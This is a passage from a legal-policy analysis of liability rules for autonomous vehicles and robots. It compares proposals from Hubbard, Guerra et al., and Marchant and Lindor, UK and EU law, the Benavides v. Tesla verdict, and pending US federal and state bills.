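Abraham and Rabin reject first-party insurance because the manufacturer, not the owner, controls how a driverless car drives. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries will also look for ways to prevent accidents that are currently unavoidable. They think the effect on innovation would be minimal because the technology is likely to be very profitable and the assessments would be more predictable than lawsuits. This is plausible for a large carmaker, but they offer no evidence about smaller firms.

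The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* extends the idea to cars that people drive. It argues that carmakers are best placed to reduce accident costs and insure against them, and that medical insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers now pay much of these costs. If so, existing law gives carmakers less reason to prevent injuries than Hubbard's cost-benefit test assumes.

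### Making the manufacturer pay when nobody was careless

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) make a more formal proposal, a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careless, the result depends on which of three existing negligence rules applies. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

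They want manufacturers to invest in safety research, and they doubt that courts can tell how much research is enough. In their model, a manufacturer facing careful operators and victims has a total cost of

K = r + wzpL/r

Here r is spending on research and safety updates, w is how much operators use the robots, and z is how much potential victims do things that expose them to the robots. The probability of an accident, before allowing for research, is p, and L is the loss from each one. More research reduces the second term, which is the cost of injuries. The total is lowest when

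wzpL/r² = 1

At that point another dollar of research prevents one dollar of injuries. Suppose wzpL equals 100, with money in millions of dollars. Spending $10 million on research leaves $10 million of injuries, for a total of $20 million. Spending either $5 million or $20 million brings the total to $25 million. A manufacturer that pays for the injuries will choose $10 million, so no court has to calculate that figure.

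Careful operators and victims would pay nothing, so both might expose themselves to too many accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could charge operators per mile or per operation, which would pass on the cost of heavier use. They acknowledge that manufacturers could not charge pedestrians this way without a contract.

The model only partly addresses Hubbard's worry about innovation. It shows why a firm already in the market would do more safety research, but does not address whether the cost of liability would keep a firm out. The formal argument that safer robots will be cheaper does not really work either, because it sets the price equal to wzpL/r², which is the saving from another dollar of research, not the cost of making another robot. The authors also say that nobody has yet observed the rule in practice.

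Their rule for which accidents count could also cause disputes. It covers harm from a robot's decisions, such as a surgical robot mistaking healthy tissue for a tumor, but not an ordinary brake failure. A victim might still need an expert to tell the two apart. Proving human carelessness should be easier, because the manufacturer would want to escape liability and could build recorders into its machines to collect the evidence.

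The earlier example of the $200 night sensor shows how these rules differ. The sensors would cost $20 million and prevent three injuries costing $15 million, so leaving them out is not a defect. Suppose the cars drive themselves, their owners maintain them properly and the three injured pedestrians were careful.

| Rule | Who pays for the injuries |
|---|---|
| Existing American law | The victims |
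| First-party insurance | The victims' own insurers, up to the policy limits |
| Gurney's strict liability | The carmaker, if the test covers accidents without a defect |
| Abraham and Rabin's fund | The fund, with carmakers' money, up to its benefit limits |
| Guerra and colleagues' rule | The carmaker |

Strict liability would not make the carmaker install the sensors, because paying $15 million for injuries costs less than spending $20 million on sensors. But it would change the incentive to invent a cheaper one. Suppose research could bring the price down to $140, or $14 million for the fleet. A carmaker that pays for the injuries would save $1 million, before the cost of the research. Under the cost-benefit test, the carmaker owes nothing today, but once the cheaper sensor exists it must install it or become liable, so it would have a financial reason not to do the research. Hubbard's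 claim that existing law balances safety and innovation does not address this problem.

### British and European law

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates paying the victim from deciding who was responsible. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person in the car. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable, such as the manufacturer. Victims who were partly at fault receive less. A policy can exclude injuries to the insured person caused by prohibited software changes or by failing to install updates that the person should have known were critical to safety.

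The car's insurer would therefore compensate the three pedestrians in the sensor example. If it could not show that the manufacturer was liable, the insurer, and ultimately motorists, would bear the cost. Proving liability would still be difficult, but the insurer can afford engineers and sees many similar crashes. This comes close to the first-party insurance Hubbard preferred, except that pedestrians do not need their own policy.

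The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement and links it to a new system under which the government authorizes vehicles as self-driving. The government planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to judge the effect on premiums or innovation.

The European Union still requires claimants to prove a defect but has made this easier. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning in deciding whether it is defective. Manufacturers can be liable for defects introduced by updates under their control.

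Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption. Hubbard had observed that American courts occasionally relax the rules for proving either a defect or causation, but almost never both in the same context. He expected no change in the burden of proof because such a change would radically expand liability. European legislators have now made one, but only for difficult cases.

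The directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, not by Hubbard's cost-benefit test. A court might therefore find the cars without night sensors defective even though the sensors cost more than the injuries. That would help the three pedestrians, but Hubbard's complaint that Section 402A is vague could also be made about this standard. Manufacturers can generally still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which may protect them from some claims over learned behavior.

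A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against businesses that use AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after finding no prospect of agreement. This matters less for car crashes than for other AI injuries, because some national laws already protect crash victims. In Germany, for example, the registered keeper of a car is generally strictly liable for injuries it causes, and compulsory insurance covers that liability.

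## Special national rules for autonomous vehicles

Some legal scholars feared that lawsuits would keep driverless cars off the road even if the cars crashed less often than human drivers. Marchant and Lindor (2012) argued in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* that manufacturers might need protection, either through immunity or through federal standards that preempt state tort law. Hubbard rejected both immunity and preemption, but he welcomed federal safety standards.

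### How a safer car could bring more lawsuits

In a federal study of 5,471 crashes, the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and the vehicle was the main cause of only 130. Carmakers are therefore seldom held liable for causing a crash. Because a driverless car has no driver to blame, Marchant and Lindor expect people injured in its crashes to blame the manufacturer. Manufacturers could then be responsible for more crashes even if the total fell. Suppose carmakers are responsible for two of every 100 crashes that human drivers have. Driverless cars might have only 20 crashes over the same distance, but their makers might be responsible for 15 of them.

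Marchant and Lindor think manufacturers would lose most of these cases. A court is supposed to judge a design by what the manufacturer knew when it built the car, but the plaintiff's expert knows exactly how the crash happened and can suggest a small change that would have prevented it. The cost of that change will seem minor compared with a death.

A jury that reasoned this way would be misapplying the cost-benefit test. In the earlier example of the night sensor, it would compare one $200 sensor with one $5 million injury and find a defect, even if sensors for the whole fleet would cost $20 million and prevent only $15 million of injuries. Juries could make this mistake, but clearer instructions might reduce the risk without giving anyone immunity.

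Marchant and Lindor also doubt that juries would give a manufacturer credit for a good overall safety record. In the 1990s General Motors argued that its pickup trucks with side-mounted gas tanks were at least as safe overall as most vehicles. A Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1994. Psychologists have found that people react especially strongly when a safety device causes harm, even if it prevents more harm than it causes.

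Manufacturers could raise prices to cover claims. But Marchant and Lindor expect buyers to undervalue protection against future accidents, so sales of the safer cars would be lower than is best for society.

### Hubbard's reply

Hubbard answers with his rule that a good overall record does not excuse leaving out a cost-effective safeguard.

His version of the test also gives manufacturers some protection against hindsight. An alternative design must make the car safer overall, not just in the crash being litigated. Moving a gas tank from the rear to the side, for example, may prevent fires in rear-end collisions but cause more in side collisions. A plaintiff who shows only that the other location would have prevented her own burns should lose. This requirement largely answers Marchant and Lindor in theory, but the pickup verdict suggests that juries may not apply the test that carefully.

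Hubbard overstates his disagreement with Marchant and Lindor when he reads them as opposing liability for any product with a net safety benefit. They concede that protection from lawsuits would weaken the incentive to improve the cars further, and they say the value of a law granting it would depend on how it balanced that effect against the safety benefit. They lean toward protection because even imperfect driverless cars would be safer than the cars now on the road.

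The remaining dispute is about how much liability delays the technology. Marchant and Lindor give no example of a company that held back an automated car for fear of lawsuits. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi later called manufacturers' concern about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment and concluded that the concern was justified.

### The case against preemption

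Under the U.S. Code, meeting a federal motor vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, including tort liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal standard can block a state claim that conflicts with it. The plaintiff argued that Honda should have installed an airbag. The federal standard required airbags in only some cars of that model year, and the Court held that it preempted the claim.

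The Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). The standard in that case let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for the inner rear seats of a minivan. The Court allowed a claim that Mazda should have installed the safer belt.

Both standards gave manufacturers a choice, so the wording alone did not settle whether people could sue. Marchant and Lindor explain that courts ask whether the lawsuit would interfere with the standard's purpose. Courts determine that purpose from the standard's history and from what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that writes these standards, has said about it. Marchant and Lindor see an opportunity for NHTSA to write and explain its rules for autonomous vehicles in a way that preempts some or all tort claims. Hubbard thinks the courts' approach creates uncertainty,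 because a manufacturer might not know whether a standard protects it until a court decides.

Congress could remove the uncertainty by expressly barring such claims. Hubbard predicts that a broad bar would face tremendous opposition, partly because people would fear "agency capture", in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. Carmakers deal with NHTSA constantly and have plenty of money, while consumers mostly rely on loose coalitions of poorly funded nonprofits. Capture would also do more damage under preemption, because victims could no longer sue when a standard was too weak.

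Supporters of driverless cars blame a different interest group, trial lawyers. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026), an opinion column, describes the industry that profits from car accidents as the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Hubbard acknowledges elsewhere that lawyers have a financial interest in preserving lawsuits, but that does not show that the lawsuits are harmful. Hubbard's more basic objection is that supporters of preemption had not shown that existing law strikes the wrong balance.

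Hubbard wanted national safety standards for autonomous vehicles. He thought manufacturers would face considerable uncertainty about liability until the government or industry set clear standards. He welcomed NHTSA's research into how drivers and automated systems should share control, how reliable the electronics were, and how to test performance. In the meantime, he advised manufacturers to push for private standards and keep records of detailed safety testing.

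### Hubbard's forecasts and the verdict against Tesla

Hubbard made four main forecasts about liability for increasingly automated cars:

- Plaintiffs would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.
- Liability costs would move from drivers to manufacturers, with cheaper driver insurance offsetting higher car prices.
- People with small injuries would often stop suing.
- Courts might require manufacturers to offer software updates. Manufacturers traditionally had no duty to recall a product unless the government ordered it, but a carmaker that can easily reach its cars has less excuse for leaving them unrepaired.

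*Benavides v. Tesla* provides some evidence on these forecasts, although it concerns driver assistance, which requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

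Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two theories of defective design that the judge allowed the jury to consider. One was that Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without cross traffic, but let them turn it on elsewhere. The other was that the car did too little to make drivers pay attention. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months, but each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. An expert testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

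In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33 percent to Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the compensatory award was Tesla's share of about $129 million in total compensatory damages.

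The judge upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, and Tesla appealed. On July 9, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million.

The case mostly supports the forecast about alternative designs. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, the plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features: software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The defense law firm WSHB notes that the court relied heavily on existing Florida products liability precedent. However, Florida also lets plaintiffs prove a defect by showing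 that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, so the verdict does not prove that the jury compared costs and benefits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the jury held Tesla liable for omitting some safety features only because it had supplied another, and that manufacturers will respond by abandoning such features. This resembles Marchant and Lindor's argument, and Hubbard's reply works well against part of it. Tesla had already told drivers where not to use Autopilot, and making the car enforce that instruction might have been cheap. Braking for obstacles outside the lane is a harder case. The Chamber says it could make cars brake for nonexistent threats, causing rear-end collisions. Under Hubbard's test, the plaintiffs would need to show that this feature would have made the car safer overall.

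The punitive damages are more awkward for Hubbard, who had dismissed the $125 million punitive award over the Ford Pinto as an extreme example. The first verdict against Tesla in a fatal Autopilot case included $200 million in punitive damages, a larger award at least before adjusting for inflation. Tesla would pay this on top of $42.6 million for its share of the harm, so its total liability would far exceed the accident costs that Hubbard's test compares with the cost of safety. An award that large could deter useful innovation, although it might also make up for injuries that never led to a payment. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled.

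The award also depended on Tesla's conduct. The jury saw evidence about the company's marketing, and Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data. Electrek reports that after the verdict the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations because a researcher had recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Still, a manufacturer that described its system accurately and preserved its records would probably face a smaller risk.

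*Benavides* is weaker evidence about the other forecasts. Tesla's one-third share of the compensatory damages shifted part of the cost from driver to manufacturer. The plaintiffs needed expert witnesses and waited six years after the crash for a verdict. This fits Hubbard's view that only people with large claims can afford to bring these cases, but one lawsuit cannot show how many people abandon small claims. The two design theories did not depend on a duty to update software. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer built the product.

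### Cars without drivers

The *Benavides* verdict leaves open how courts should define a defect when no person is supposed to supervise the car. Both theories in that case concerned how Tesla dealt with a human driver. In a driverless case, the plaintiff would have to challenge the driving itself and might need to show how better software would have handled the same situation.

In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another driver had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about twenty feet. Cruise settled with her, so no court decided whether the car was defective. The most immediate penalty came from California regulators, who suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed and growing competition.

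Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. It did so under ordinary tort law, which is good evidence that liability would not keep driverless cars off the road altogether. It is much weaker evidence about smaller companies, since few could absorb the losses that Waymo's parent could.

Robotaxis also change Hubbard's forecast about insurance, which assumed that people would buy and insure their own cars. A company that runs its own fleet pays for both the cars and the accidents, and passes the cost on to passengers through fares. This weakens Marchant and Lindor's worry that buyers will undervalue safety, because the company can calculate its savings from fewer crashes.

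### Federal and state proposals

In 2012 Marchant and Lindor noted that NHTSA had no safety standards specific to autonomous vehicles. In July 2026 the federal government was still developing requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It had also moved to relax some older rules. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a June proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars.

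The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a manufacturer could not sell an automated vehicle without a safety case, meaning claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe. The safety case would have to cover, for example, how the vehicle detects pedestrians and recognizes conditions it cannot handle. The manufacturer would also report crashes and miles driven to a national database.

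According to the summary site PolicyRisk, the bill would stop states from blocking vehicles that have the required safety case, but compliance would not remove common-law liability. The bill is close to what Hubbard wanted because it would set national standards and still let victims sue.

Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that a House panel advanced this bill by 12 votes to 11 in February and that Debbie Dingell, one of its original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it. Members disagreed about limits on state authority, among other things. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that unions resisted the bill too. If a bill that preserves tort claims meets this much opposition, Hubbard was probably right that a bill abolishing them would be hard to pass.

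The U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026) nevertheless proposes something close to the broad preemption he had in mind. Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis, who also sponsored the RISE Act, introduced the bill on August 6. Its stated purpose is to bar common-law liability for failing to build or equip a motor vehicle beyond what the applicable federal standards require.

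Suppose the night sensors would cost $20 million and prevent $25 million of injuries, but no federal standard requires them. Existing law makes the carmaker liable for leaving them out. If the bill barred the victims' claims, the carmaker could save $20 million and owe nothing. Safety would then depend on NHTSA noticing every worthwhile improvement and requiring it promptly, which seems unlikely for software that changes constantly.

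State laws that define the operator of an automated vehicle can determine who gets a traffic ticket, but they do not settle who pays for injuries. A 2017 Texas law named the automated driving system's owner as the operator for the purpose of traffic laws, while Florida treats the system itself as the operator when it is engaged. The system has no money of its own, so an injured person in Florida still needs a legal claim against a company or an individual.

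Some state legislators want to limit those claims. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek. A Utah bill proposed that year would limit suits against some developers of automated driving systems to certain types of claims and create a defense for products that meet state-of-the-art technology standards. That defense resembles the one Hubbard favored for programming errors, but under the law he defends, meeting a standard would not by itself defeat a victim's claim.
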